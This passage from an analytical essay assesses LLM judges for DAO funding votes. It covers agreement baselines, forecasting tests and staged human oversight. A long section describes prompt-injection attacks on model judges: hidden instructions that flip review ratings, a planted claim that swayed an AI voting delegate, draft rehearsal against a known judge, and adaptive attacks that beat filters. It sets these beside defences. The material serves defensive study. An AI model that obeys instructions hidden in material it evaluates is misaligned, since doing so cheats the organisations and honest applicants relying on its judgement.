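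Capponi and colleagues therefore ran the agent again using only information available when voting opened, such as the proposal's text, the proposer's reputation and similar past proposals. Agreement fell slightly, from 92.5% to 91.7%. The agent's choice differed between the two runs on 134 proposals, and the run that included later information produced about 26 more matches overall.

So the tally explains little of the high agreement. The agent evidently wasn't copying it, because naming the leading option just before a vote closed would match almost every result, including the close ones, and the agent didn't do that well. But agreement would also drop by less than a point if nearly all the proposals passed and the agent said yes to nearly all of them with or without the tally.

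Hiding the tally doesn't remove results that the model learned in training. Snapshot has published votes since 2020, and forums and news sites discuss the larger ones, so some of these decisions were probably in GPT-4o mini's training data. Even if the model doesn't recall a vote to add a token to Aave, it could have learned that Aave later supported that token, which reveals that the vote passed.

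Researchers could check whether a model is remembering vote outcomes by comparing its agreement with human decisions on votes held before and after its training data ends. If agreement were 95% before and 85% after, with similar approval rates in both periods, memory would be a likely cause of the difference. Memory probably affected the PowerDAO test less, because a model that remembered PowerDAO's decisions and relied on them should have agreed with them more than 52% of the time.

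### Prices after the vote

Capponi and colleagues also asked whether the agent's choices were good for the DAO. They checked whether the DAO's token price rose relative to the market within three days either side of the vote, and did the same for the total value of users' deposited assets. The table shows how often each rose for the options the agent chose and for those the DAO adopted.

| Type of proposal | Price rose: agent | Price rose: DAO | Deposits rose: agent | Deposits rose: DAO |
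|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, protocol change | 45.9% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Two options, no change | 52.2% | 47.9% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| More options, protocol change | 49.7% | 46.0% | 55.3% | 54.0% |
| More options, no change | 32.0% | 47.1% | 48.0% | 54.3% |

The figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the agent's choices are economically valid and not random. In the first row, the agent and the DAO made the same choice 99% of the time, so their percentages could hardly differ. The agent looks slightly better on price in the next two rows and much worse in the last, which has only 71 proposals. The paper's summary gives a range of 46% to 52% for the agent's price results and leaves out the 32%.

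Human decisions are also a weak baseline. In every row of the table, the token price rose after fewer than half of the DAOs' own decisions, so matching that record doesn't show good judgement. A useful baseline would be how often the same tokens rose in weeks with no vote.

More fundamentally, the market reacts only to the decision the DAO made. Suppose the agent would have rejected the developers' fraud-warning tool, but the DAO funded it and the token's price fell. The fall might mean the agent was right, but nobody knows how the price would have moved after a rejection. A $50,000 grant is also too small to noticeably move the price of a large DAO's token within three days, even if the tool turns out to be very useful.

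### The KlimaDAO study

The highest reported agreement is 97%, in *Intelligent Decentralized Governance* (Chen, Hsu and Tsai, 2025). Their system reads a proposal from KlimaDAO, which deals in carbon credits, along with charts of the DAO's finances, and reasons step by step to a recommendation. Its recommendations matched 63 of 65 past decisions.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 65 proposals passed or compare the system with a baseline that approves every proposal. KlimaDAO discusses each proposal on its forum and holds an informal poll before the binding vote, so most weak proposals probably never reach that vote. If KlimaDAO approved 63 of the 65, approving every proposal would also have matched 97% of its decisions.

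The prompt also includes the previous vote's result and asks the model to review its last recommendation if it was inappropriate. This gives the model evidence of how KlimaDAO tends to vote, though not the current result, so high agreement is easier to get and less informative about merit.

The system also writes different recommendations for different kinds of investor. In the paper's example, it advises long-term holders to choose option A and short-term traders to choose option B. When two recommendations differ on a yes/no vote, one of them is bound to match the result. The paper doesn't explain which recommendation counted towards the 97%.

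Chen and colleagues found errors in 21 of the 65 analyses, including wrong figures, misused terms and steps that contradicted one another. Without step-by-step reasoning, 39 analyses had errors. Only two of the system's recommendations differed from the vote, so at least 19 matched it despite an error in the analysis. Most of the errors were small, such as 11.5 million instead of 11.25 million, but a DAO that checked only the agreement rate would not have found them.

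The turnout gain is an assumption. The simulation supposes that all members who had voted before but skipped the current proposal read the system's explanation, and that 60% of them then vote, which gives 40% more voters. The paper also tries other rates.

| Assumed share who start voting | Projected rise in turnout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 55% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 40.0% |
| 65% | 43.3% |
| 70% | 46.7% |

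Each projection is two-thirds of the assumed rate next to it, so the simulation only multiplies that rate by a constant. No member read an explanation and then decided whether to vote.

The 60% rests on a correlation. KlimaDAO's "high-clarity" proposals had 20% to 45% higher turnout than others, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that clear explanations bring people in. But they measure clarity by the mood of the forum. A program labels posts as positive, neutral or negative, and if $p_i$ is the share with each label, the proposal counts as clear when the entropy

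$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

is below 0.4. A forum with 90% positive posts, 5% neutral and 5% negative scores 0.39 and just qualifies. One split 60/20/20 scores 0.95. The measure therefore picks out proposals on which nearly everyone in the forum feels the same way, and these could be badly written. Higher turnout on popular proposals doesn't show that an explanation would bring out members who stayed at home. A DAO could find out by sending explanations to a random half of its lapsed voters and comparing how many in each half vote.

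### A newer test, on questions of fact

All three of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The closest 2026 test, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, used disputed bets instead of funding proposals. Five models searched for evidence and ruled on 259 disputes over how bets should pay out on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models applied Polymarket's rules, and their rulings were compared with the final rulings made by UMA, a decentralised arbitration system. Based on the majority of three runs, the best three models, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with UMA 88–90% of the time.

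This is far better than the 54% on contested DAO votes, and every case had been disputed. But the cases also differ from DAO votes, because a careful reader can usually work out whether an event happened under written rules, while a decision such as whether a DAO should spend $50,000 on a fraud-warning tool depends partly on what its members want. The models were told to use only evidence from before each ruling, but some later articles may still have got through. The result also needs a baseline, such as how often a program that always answered "no" would agree with UMA.

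This evidence suggests that a DAO could use models for the factual parts of a decision, such as whether a team delivered the milestones of its last grant. It is weaker evidence that models can predict or replace a vote on what to fund next.

### Why a better judge might disagree more

So far, agreement has counted as success. But if members make mistakes, a judge that makes fewer will disagree with them. Suppose each proposal has a right answer, members choose it with probability $q$, the judge chooses it with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. On yes/no votes, they agree with probability

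$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If members are right 70% of the time, a judge who is right 60% of the time agrees with them on 54% of proposals, and a perfect judge agrees with them on 70%. A judge who copies the members agrees with them on 100% but is still right only 70% of the time. Any agreement above 70% means the judge shares some of the members' mistakes.

GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 70 proposals that PowerDAO approved. The test can't show whether GPT-5 judged these proposals better than PowerDAO did. It may instead have rejected good proposals because their descriptions were short and written for members who already knew the projects.

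There are good reasons to doubt that past votes closely track merit. By default, Snapshot shows voters who the proposer is, how the proposer voted and which option is ahead. Balietti and colleagues found a 27.1-point advantage for approving choices, but it shrinks to 7.7 points in votes where the proposer had also voted. Much of members' apparent approval of proposals may therefore be support for whatever the proposer backs. A program that always picked the proposer's choice might match past votes very well without reading the proposals, so researchers should report its score next to the model's.

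Voting power also depends on wealth. In the invented vote on the fraud-warning tool, two large holders outvoted 118 other members, and a judge that sided with the 118 would be marked wrong. The contested votes in DAO-AI showed a similar split. On average, 66.8% of individual voters chose the same option as the agent, but they held only 45.3% of the voting power. The agent scored 54.2% against the official results, and it would probably have scored higher if every voter had counted equally.

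Whether a model's decision is correct depends on what the organisation wants the model to do. If the model is meant to vote on behalf of members who don't take part, its decisions should be compared with what those members would choose. Past results are a poor guide to this because they reflect the people who did vote. If the model is meant to help the organisation spend money well, its decisions should be compared with how the projects turned out. DAO-AI mixes the two, because it prompts the model to choose the option that will maximise the organisation's long-term growth but evaluates the choice by whether it matched the vote.

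### Expert scores

A DAO could have specialists score old proposals on each criterion, without seeing the vote results, and compare their scores with the model's. This would show which criteria the model misjudges, which a comparison of yes/no decisions can't. For example, GPT-5 might agree with security experts about security but score every budget 30 points too low, an error the DAO could correct.

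This method is weak because experts disagree. If two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.2, as in the study of 4,000 social science proposals mentioned earlier, one reviewer's score is mostly noise. Even a model that perfectly predicted the long-run average of all experts would correlate with a single expert at only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. The reliability formula for repeated runs also applies to people. Averaging five such experts gives a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.8 takes 16. That is too many for routine use, but a DAO might manage it once, for a test set of perhaps 30 proposals. It would need far fewer experts for narrow questions on which specialists agree more, such as whether a contract has a security flaw.

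### Delivered results

The most convincing test of a funding decision is whether the project delivers, and PowerDAO's votes show how such a test could work. GPT-5 would have accepted 24 of the 70 proposals that PowerDAO approved and rejected the other 46. Suppose somebody checked which of the funding requests among them led to projects that delivered. If 83% of those GPT-5 accepted had delivered, compared with 50% of those it rejected, its strictness would look useful even though it often disagreed with PowerDAO's voters. If the two rates were about equal, its rejections would not help PowerDAO choose projects.

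This test covers only projects that received money, so it can't show whether the 20 proposals that GPT-4-mini accepted and PowerDAO rejected would have succeeded. A DAO could learn a little about such cases by using a small part of its budget to fund a few rejected proposals chosen by lottery, though members may not like paying for proposals they voted down.

Delivery is also an incomplete measure of value, because the developers could finish the fraud-warning tool on time and still have no users. The DAO should decide what counts as success before it looks at the results, so that it can't pick a definition that makes its judge look good. For instance, it could require a working release within six months and 1,000 regular users after a year.

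Karim suggests in *Cybergov V0* that a later version of his system could look up past proposals and how they performed. He would have to test that version on projects newer than the ones it looks up.

### Forecasts made before the vote

A DAO can also test a model judge by having it forecast what a proposal will achieve. When voting opens, for example, the model might give a 70% chance that developers will release a proposed tool within six months if the DAO funds it. The DAO records the forecast publicly and scores it after the six months. The forecast comes before both the vote and the result, so neither can have influenced it through training data or a running tally.

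The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If 60% of funded projects deliver, a forecaster who always predicts 60% scores 0.24. A judge that sorts the projects into two equal groups and correctly predicts delivery rates of 80% and 40% scores 0.20. The always-60% forecaster is the counterpart of the program that accepts everything, and a judge adds nothing unless it scores below 0.24.

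Members could forecast the same events as the model, which would allow a fairer comparison than past votes do. The DAO would give 20 members and the model the same documents, ask each for the chance that each project delivers, and score all the forecasts in the same way. Neither token holdings nor agreement between the model and the members would affect the scores.

The main drawback is that results take a long time to collect. A DAO that funds 30 projects a year would have only 30 results to score after the first year, and a gap of 0.04 in the Brier score could easily be due to chance in a sample that small. The DAO may also have replaced the model by then. It would help to have the model predict shorter-term milestones, such as whether the developers publish working code within 30 days, and several DAOs could pool their results.

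Even if a model predicted the tool's effects accurately, members would still have to decide, based on their values, whether those effects are worth $50,000.

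## Proposals written to manipulate the score

The applicants in those comparisons wrote for human voters. Once a model's score decides who gets $50,000, some applicants will write for the model instead, and a few of them will cheat.

### Why text in a proposal can act as an instruction

A language model receives the DAO's instructions and the developers' proposal as one stream of text. It is trained to follow instructions in some parts of that text and treat other parts only as information, but nothing enforces the distinction, so it sometimes follows instructions that an applicant has written into the proposal. By contrast, an ordinary program keeps its code separate from its data, so a figure in a budget can't change how the program adds up the budget.

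Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 scientific papers on a public preprint site in July 2025 that contained instructions hidden from human readers. Many used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. The true number is probably higher, because authors can remove an instruction before making a paper public. Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. However, all 18 papers asked for a favourable review, which Lin points out is unnecessary for a trap.

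Those authors stood to gain a publication, while applicants to a DAO, who often use pseudonyms, stand to gain money. If a hidden instruction raises the chance of a $50,000 grant by 10 percentage points, it is worth $5,000 on average and takes a minute to write. A DAO can ban applicants it catches, but a ban does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

People other than the applicant may also be able to influence the score. The system built by Capponi and colleagues reads the forum discussion as well as the proposal, so anyone allowed to post there could try to raise or lower the proposal's score.

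### Four kinds of manipulation

The developers could also cheat without prompt injection. They could pad their request with impressive language that adds no information, or invent evidence, such as a claim that an earlier tool had 40,000 users. They could also test many drafts on the same judge and submit the one that scores highest.

Each kind of manipulation needs a different defence. A filter for hidden commands won't catch an invented user count, and a fact check won't catch a proposal that is true but carefully rehearsed. *When AI reviews science* (2026) similarly separates hidden instructions in scientific papers from academic jargon and misleading conclusions.

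### Instructions hidden in conference papers

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, September 2025) tested prompt injection by having ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Each model read every paper as submitted, then with a short added instruction to praise it, and then with one to criticise it. The table shows how often six of the models gave a rating that meant acceptance, which human reviewers did 43% of the time. The last column shows how often a model gave a rating that wasn't on the conference's scale.

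| Model | No instruction | Told to praise | Told to criticise | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of papers without the added text, 100% when the text told it to praise them, and none when the text told it to criticise them. The fall to zero better shows how much control the text had, because the acceptance rate could rise by only six percentage points. Three other models, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Medium, also accepted at least 99% of papers when told to praise them and none when told to criticise them.

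Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly reacted, but more than half of their ratings were invalid. Keuper speculates that models are easy to manipulate because they can follow instructions precisely. If so, the three models' resistance is of no use to a DAO, because they would also fail to follow its scoring rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits this pattern less well. It got the format wrong as often as Llama, yet the instruction to criticise halved its acceptance rate.

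The prompt for every model in Keuper's study also included a conference acceptance rate of less than 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 94% of papers, so a DAO shouldn't expect a model to become selective because its prompt includes a low funding rate.

### Why other studies found smaller effects

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers and found that a general hidden request for a positive review raised its average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. This small increase seems hard to reconcile with a jump from 54% to 100% in the same model.

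Much of the difference comes from how highly the models rated papers before any attack. GPT-5-mini gave 82% of the ICLR papers in their sample a rating of 6 or more without hidden text. Keuper counts a 6 as acceptance, so by his measure an attack could have raised the acceptance rate by at most 18 percentage points, compared with 46 in his test.

The tasks and the hidden requests also differed. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a reference paper for each rating and told it to award that rating only to a better paper, while Keuper's models had only a description of the scale. When Zhu and colleagues asked specifically for the top score, GPT-5-mini, which had never given it otherwise, gave it to 30% of papers, and the older GPT-4o mini gave it to nearly 57%.

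An attack's success can depend heavily on its wording. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, repeating an instruction made little consistent difference to Gemini 3 Flash, but rewording it turned a weak attack into one with almost total control, so a judge that resists one instruction may still follow another. The wording of the DAO's own prompt also matters. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for critical comments. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites tests in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

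A small average effect can also hide large individual ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, added manipulative text to 50 rejected papers and gave them to four automated review systems. Their own system's rating rose by only 0.26 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85. The system noticed the text in eight papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations. If those eight ratings fell by 3 points each, the other 42 must have risen by about 0.9 points on average. A DAO that looked only at the overall average would conclude that its judge was nearly immune to manipulation, even if most manipulated proposals had gained.

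### Newer models

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, from May 2026, is the newest broad comparison and tested 12 models on 898 papers. Its method hides an instruction in a paper so that people see ordinary text where software extracts the instruction. For each model, the table covers the papers it had rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, and gives the range across three conferences.

| Model and release | Rating rose | Rating reached 8 or more |
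|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest model in the test and among the easiest to manipulate, so a recent release date does not guarantee resistance. Relying on a single test can also be misleading, since the same instruction raised 96% of GPT-4o mini's low ratings at one conference and 26% at another.

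For GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku, the true effect may be even smaller than the table suggests. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* compared one clean run with one manipulated run and didn't repeat the clean run, so some of those increases are presumably noise. The lack of a repeat also undermines its finding that hidden instructions soften criticism. Claude Haiku listed fewer negative points in 39% of the manipulated reviews, but random variation alone would produce a drop in a little under half of them.

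The study used one basic instruction, and a determined attacker would try others. Before relying on any model, a DAO should add several kinds of instruction to its own old proposals and compare the scores with those from repeated runs on the unaltered proposals.

### Evidence from outside paper review

Paper review provides only indirect evidence about governance. Conference papers are long and technical, and the models rated them on scales that DAOs don't use. DAO members can also read a proposal and complain before the DAO pays out any money. A model that judges DAO proposals will have the same basic weakness, because it also reads its instructions and the applicant's text together, but manipulation may succeed at a different rate.

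Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a test closer to a governance vote. Its author, a political scientist, gave Claude Opus 4.5 his views on corporate governance and asked it how to vote on a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. Claude recommended voting no, as he would have. He then hid a message in the proposal claiming that large investors supported it, and Claude switched to yes.

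He also built a delegate on Claude Sonnet 4 that followed the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote. On 35 real shareholder proposals, it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time. This figure measures only how well the delegate imitated ISS, and he didn't try to manipulate its vote on all 35 proposals. He reports one case in which this delegate changed its vote from no to yes, on a proposal that Disney publish a report on its diversity efforts. It did so after he added a visible section to the proposal claiming that institutional investors considered the subject a priority.

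Two reversals don't establish a success rate, and Free Systems reports no repeated runs that would rule out ordinary variation. Various reframings swayed a model without the ISS principles much more easily than the model that had them, so detailed criteria seem to leave less room for persuasion. Both successful attacks relied on false claims about who supported the proposal, so a DAO could tell its judge to ignore such claims and score only what the proposal would do.

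### Attacks on a group's summary

A larger study, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025), looked at models that write a joint statement from several people's opinions. The opinions came from a British experiment on policy questions such as the minimum wage. The study replaced one opinion in a group of three to six with a manipulative text, then checked whether the joint statement agreed with the policy, disagreed with it or was ambiguous. The models were all small: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B.

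The attacks were most effective when a group was evenly split. Direct orders, and claims that agreement was impossible, tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, though the results varied widely. If the same holds for DAOs, manipulation will be most effective on contested requests, where it is also most likely to change the decision.

Gudiño and colleagues then added three defences. They filtered out texts that looked like attacks, used software to reduce each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and retrained the models to work out the group's overall position correctly. The filter caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions. But the filter and the summaries together helped only inconsistently, and when opinions were almost evenly split they sometimes did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement came from retraining.

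After retraining, attacks rarely reversed the result in groups with a clear majority. Nearly all the remaining errors in those groups were statements that had become ambiguous. In evenly split groups, the models still often turned balanced opinions into clear agreement or disagreement.

Part of that failure probably comes from the design of the test. Suppose two people support a policy and two oppose it, and the attack replaces one opponent's text with a supportive one. If the model counts the new text as an opinion, there are three opinions in support and one opposed. If its filter deletes the text, there are two in support and one opposed. In both cases, a statement that leans towards support is a fair summary of what the model received, but the test counts it as a failure. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gudiño and colleagues report that the retrained models also lost the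 balance without an attack.

Retraining also made the models change some assessments when there was no attack. This happened in fewer than 20% of cases for most groups, but in more than half for groups that leaned moderately against a policy. A DAO would need to measure these false alarms before adopting a defence, since they all affect honest participants.

### Persuasion and invented evidence

Applicants can raise a score without hiding anything. The AI-rewritten papers that gained points in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* broke no conference rule, because conferences let authors improve their writing with AI. The rewriting model also had the earlier AI review of each paper, which included the judge's criticisms. Rewriting raised the average similarity between papers by 6.5%. If DAO applicants did the same, members would find it harder to tell the proposals apart,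 and the judge might too.

False evidence is harder to deal with, because a false statement that a judge can't check will mislead it however well it reads. In *BadScientist* (2025), an AI agent wrote papers with fabricated results, and LLM reviewers often accepted them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and recommended accepting it anyway. A DAO can at least prevent this by having its software hold any proposal whose review raises such a concern, whatever the score.

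But models raise these concerns unreliably. When reviewing and looking for fabrication at the same time, OpenAI's o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the others, while GPT-4.1 flagged no papers. If 5% of a DAO's proposals contained fabricated evidence and its judge had o3's error rates, the judge would flag 47% of all proposals, and only about one in eleven of those would contain fabricated evidence.

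Checking claims against outside sources is more promising than judging whether they sound true. If the developers say that 40,000 people used their last tool and the tool ran on a blockchain, the DAO can count the accounts that used it (though one person may control many accounts). It can also ask a partner named in the proposal whether the partnership exists. These checks take more work than asking a model for its opinion, but a well-written lie is less likely to pass them.

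### Rehearsing against a known judge

Averaging the scores for unchanged text stops applicants from resubmitting it until they get a high score by chance, but it doesn't stop an applicant who changes the text each time. If the DAO publishes its prompt and uses a model that anyone can run, the applicant can test drafts privately and submit only once.

Suppose the developers write 20 drafts with identical facts, and the judge's long-run scores for these drafts have a standard deviation of 5. The best draft will score about 9.3 points above the average draft. A request that deserves 52 would score about 61 and pass a cut-off of 60. If the developers run the judge only once per draft, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, they will often miss the best draft but still gain 6.6 points on average.

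*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns a particular judge's biases by querying it repeatedly, then raises the scores the judge gives without changing the content. This is more efficient than trying drafts at random.

Separate scores for each criterion show rejected applicants what to improve, but they also show dishonest applicants what to fake. A reasonable compromise would be to require applicants to list the facts they changed each time they resubmit, and to rescore only the criteria those facts affect. A smaller budget would then lead to a new treasury score, but a more persuasive introduction wouldn't change any score. This wouldn't stop applicants from privately testing drafts before they first submit, which the DAO can't see.

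### Reading the page as a person sees it

The simplest defence against hidden text is to give the model an image of the page. Keuper found that software reading the text stored in a document picked up hidden instructions that software reading an image of the same page missed. The image has to replace the stored text. Teo and colleagues gave their system both, and it detected the manipulation in only 8 of 50 papers, although they think the image helped.

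Lin describes a useful variation that compares the stored text with the text recognised from the image and flags any mismatch. This can alert the DAO to attempted manipulation as well as block it. Image recognition can misread a digit in a budget, so people would have to check some innocent mismatches.

The same principle applies to the many DAO proposals that are forum posts. The software should first render the page as members will see it, then give the model only what is visible. This takes little effort, and every DAO should do it. It would have stopped the attack on the Microsoft proposal but not the one on the Disney proposal, where the added section was in plain view.

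### Separating instructions from data

A DAO can mark where the proposal begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything between the marks as material to judge. Developers can also train models to treat marked text this way. Both are worthwhile, but the model still receives a single stream of text, and applicants can imitate the marks unless the software removes copies from their proposals.

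Filters are meant to catch an instruction before it reaches the judge. The filter in the digital-democracy study detected 99.3% of attacks, but the researchers had written those attacks in advance. Someone who knows which filter a DAO uses can keep rewriting an instruction until it passes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) used attacks that adapt to the judge, and 42% of them succeeded against all the tested filters and checks combined. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a commercial judge run by Alibaba that blocked conventional attacks, but a combination of two techniques raised the average score it gave from about 1.5 to over 6.

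### Extracting facts before scoring

A DAO could have one model fill in a form with the amount requested, the milestones, the dates and the team's past projects, and show the judge only the form. A field that accepts only a number can't contain an instruction, and impressive prose never reaches the judge. The first model should separately record the sentence each entry came from, so that software can confirm that a requested amount, such as $50,000, appears in the proposal. The DAO should keep those sentences out of the judge's prompt because they could contain the attack.

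The model that fills in the form still reads the original text, so an attacker can target that model instead. In a system like Cybergov, a successful attack would mislead all three voting models at once. The form also doesn't filter out invented facts, and it has no field for some good reasons to fund a project. The mixed results for summaries in the digital-democracy study are another reason for caution, though the software in that study kept free-text reasons, which give an attacker far more room than numbers and dates.

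### Comparing scores with suspect text removed

If a sentence contains nothing relevant to the criteria, deleting it shouldn't change the score. A DAO can therefore score a proposal with and without the suspect text and investigate any large difference. With five runs of each version and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, a drop of more than about 5 points would occur by chance 5% of the time.

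This works well when a sentence has already drawn attention, but much less well as a general search. If the software removes each of ten sections in turn, the threshold for flagging a section has to rise to about 8 points to keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%, so an instruction that adds 6 points would often go undetected. Deleting an honest section also lowers the score if that section contains the budget. None of the studies above tested this method, so a DAO would first have to try it on old proposals with planted instructions.

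### Secret or varied prompts

A secret prompt makes it harder for applicants to rehearse, but members can't check the prompt while it stays secret. The DAO could publish a hash of the prompt before applications open and the prompt itself after the round. The prompt stays secret from applicants only if the people who approved it don't apply for money or share it with those who do.

Varying the scoring prompt requires less secrecy than hiding it. The DAO could approve ten wordings in public and choose one at random after the deadline, so applicants would have to write proposals that score well under all ten. It could also vary the model in this way, though attacks built for one model often work on others. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that an attack built for one open model worked on another 50–63% of the time.

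In the same research, attacks succeeded against 39% of committees of three models, 27% of committees of five and 19% of committees of seven, the best result of any defence tested. Size alone may not explain the improvement. If the committees voted by majority and attacks succeeded against each model independently and at the same rate, going from three models to seven would reduce success only from 39% to about 35%. The larger committees may have included models that were more resistant, in which case a DAO would do better to choose those models than to add more weak ones.

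### Buterin's objection and his alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in September 2025 that naive AI governance is a bad idea because, if an AI allocates funding, people will put instructions to hand over the money in as many places as they can. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025), he was responding to a demonstration in which a malicious calendar invitation made ChatGPT leak a user's private emails.

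The objection is strong against a single model whose vote is binding, but weaker against an advisory score, because members can ignore a score that looks absurd. Its strength also depends on how easily the model can be fooled. Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, replied that developers would solve the problem fairly quickly. Eight months later, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that GPT-5.4 mostly resisted a basic attack and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not, so he was right about some models at most. Another reply was that smart contracts could restrict what an AI can do. A limit on each payment would protect the rest of the treasury, but a dishonest applicant could still collect up to the limit.

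Buterin prefers what he calls info finance, an open market in which anyone can enter a model and a human jury evaluates the results. The models would differ, and their owners and outside observers would earn money by finding and fixing faults. This is attractive because attackers keep adapting, and the market would give people a reason to keep looking for new attacks after the original designers have stopped.

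Kannan's criticism of this plan is more persuasive than his optimism about the models. He doubts that markets suit public goods, because it often never becomes clear what deserved funding. The jury's opinion then becomes the standard, and the market rewards models that predict it. If jurors like confident writing or believe an invented user count, the winning models will learn to score such proposals highly.

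An open market also lets in people with a stake in the results. An applicant could enter a model that scores requests fairly for months and then favours one. If the jury examined one decision in 20 at random, deterring a $50,000 fraud would require a deposit of at least $950,000 from the model's owner. Few honest developers could afford that, so the jury would also have to select some cases deliberately, such as those with large payments or sharp disagreement between models.

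## What human review has to do

Buterin's jury would examine a sample of decisions that models had already made. Jansen and Verdot plan a DAO in three stages, with people doing less at each stage and nothing in the last.

### The three stages and the evidence for each

Members score proposals at the first stage and approve or reject the agents' recommendation at the second. At the third stage, the agents' result is final.

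To justify the first stage, a DAO needs evidence that members will do the extra work. With three criteria and two options, a member enters six scores instead of clicking once, which could reduce turnout further. The DAO could use the scoring form for a random half of its proposals and compare turnout between the two halves.

The second stage needs the tests described in earlier sections, such as repeated runs, paired versions and planted instructions. But those tests cover only the model, and people who have seen its recommendation may decide worse than either the model or unaided members. The DAO should therefore compare the model, unaided members and members who have seen the recommendation on the same proposals. Members at this stage also need to see the score on each criterion before they vote. Jansen and Verdot put those scores in a report that includes the final outcome, so members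 would apparently get them too late.

The third stage needs much more evidence, because nobody can stop a bad approval. Jansen and Verdot's own replay doesn't supply it, since rejecting every proposal beat all three models under their ten-to-one cost rule. Even a perfect trial says little if it is short. If a DAO checks $n$ approvals and finds no serious error, the true error rate $q$ could plausibly be as high as the value that solves

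$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$. To show that fewer than 1% of approvals are seriously wrong, the DAO needs about 300 approvals without a serious error. At 30 grants a year, that takes ten years, and replacing the model restarts the count. A DAO that pays hundreds of small rewards for bug reports could collect the same evidence in months, so it makes sense to try full automation there first.

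The second stage can also show whether human review still improves funding decisions. When members fund a project against the model's advice, the DAO can check whether the project delivers. If most of these projects fail, the case for the third stage gets stronger. As before, this check covers only funded projects.

### Whether agents should decide alone

Jansen and Verdot recommend full automation mainly for decisions that are urgent or that few people take part in. They cite turnout as low as 20–30% of token holders even on critical votes. In the invented vote on the fraud-warning tool, two holders outvoted 118 other members, so the humans in control of that decision were two people. A published rule that treats every request alike might well be fairer than that.

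Human review also takes time. If a careful reading takes 45 minutes, one person needs 375 hours to read 500 proposals. If members approve every recommendation without reading it, the second stage produces the same decisions as the third, while giving the impression that somebody checked them.

Speed is a weaker reason to automate decisions about grants, because developers lose little by waiting a week. It is a stronger reason when somebody is draining the treasury and a program could freeze payments within seconds. People can lift a freeze the next day, but they usually can't recover a payment, so urgency mostly justifies automating decisions that are easy to undo.

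The first argument against full automation is that someone has to answer for a bad decision and be able to correct its cause. A DAO that automates fully can still hold people accountable by naming those who approved the criteria, the prompt and the model, but they must then have the authority to suspend the system.

Applicants also need a way to contest a decision. At the third stage, Jansen and Verdot give rejected applicants a report and let them improve and resubmit their proposals. Revising a proposal doesn't help if the model read $50,000 as $500,000, because the mistake isn't in the proposal.

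The hardest objection to automation concerns conflicts of values. A model might correctly predict that the fraud-warning tool will save traders $2 million and ruin three honest token issuers, but the members should decide whether that is acceptable. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that members already decided how to handle the conflicts they foresaw when they set the weights. But the weights don't settle conflicts that members didn't foresee, such as the one in the Cardano case below.

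### What seeing the model's score does to a reviewer

If people stay involved, the DAO has to choose when they see the model's score. Showing it before they score the request saves time but can bias them towards the model's score. Suppose a reviewer would give a request 52 unaided and the model gives it 76. If the reviewer moves 40% of the way towards the model's score, they record 61.6, and the request passes a cut-off of 60. The gap between the two scores also shrinks from 24 points to 14.4, so a DAO that orders a second reading for gaps of 20 or more won't order one, and will miss the disagreement.

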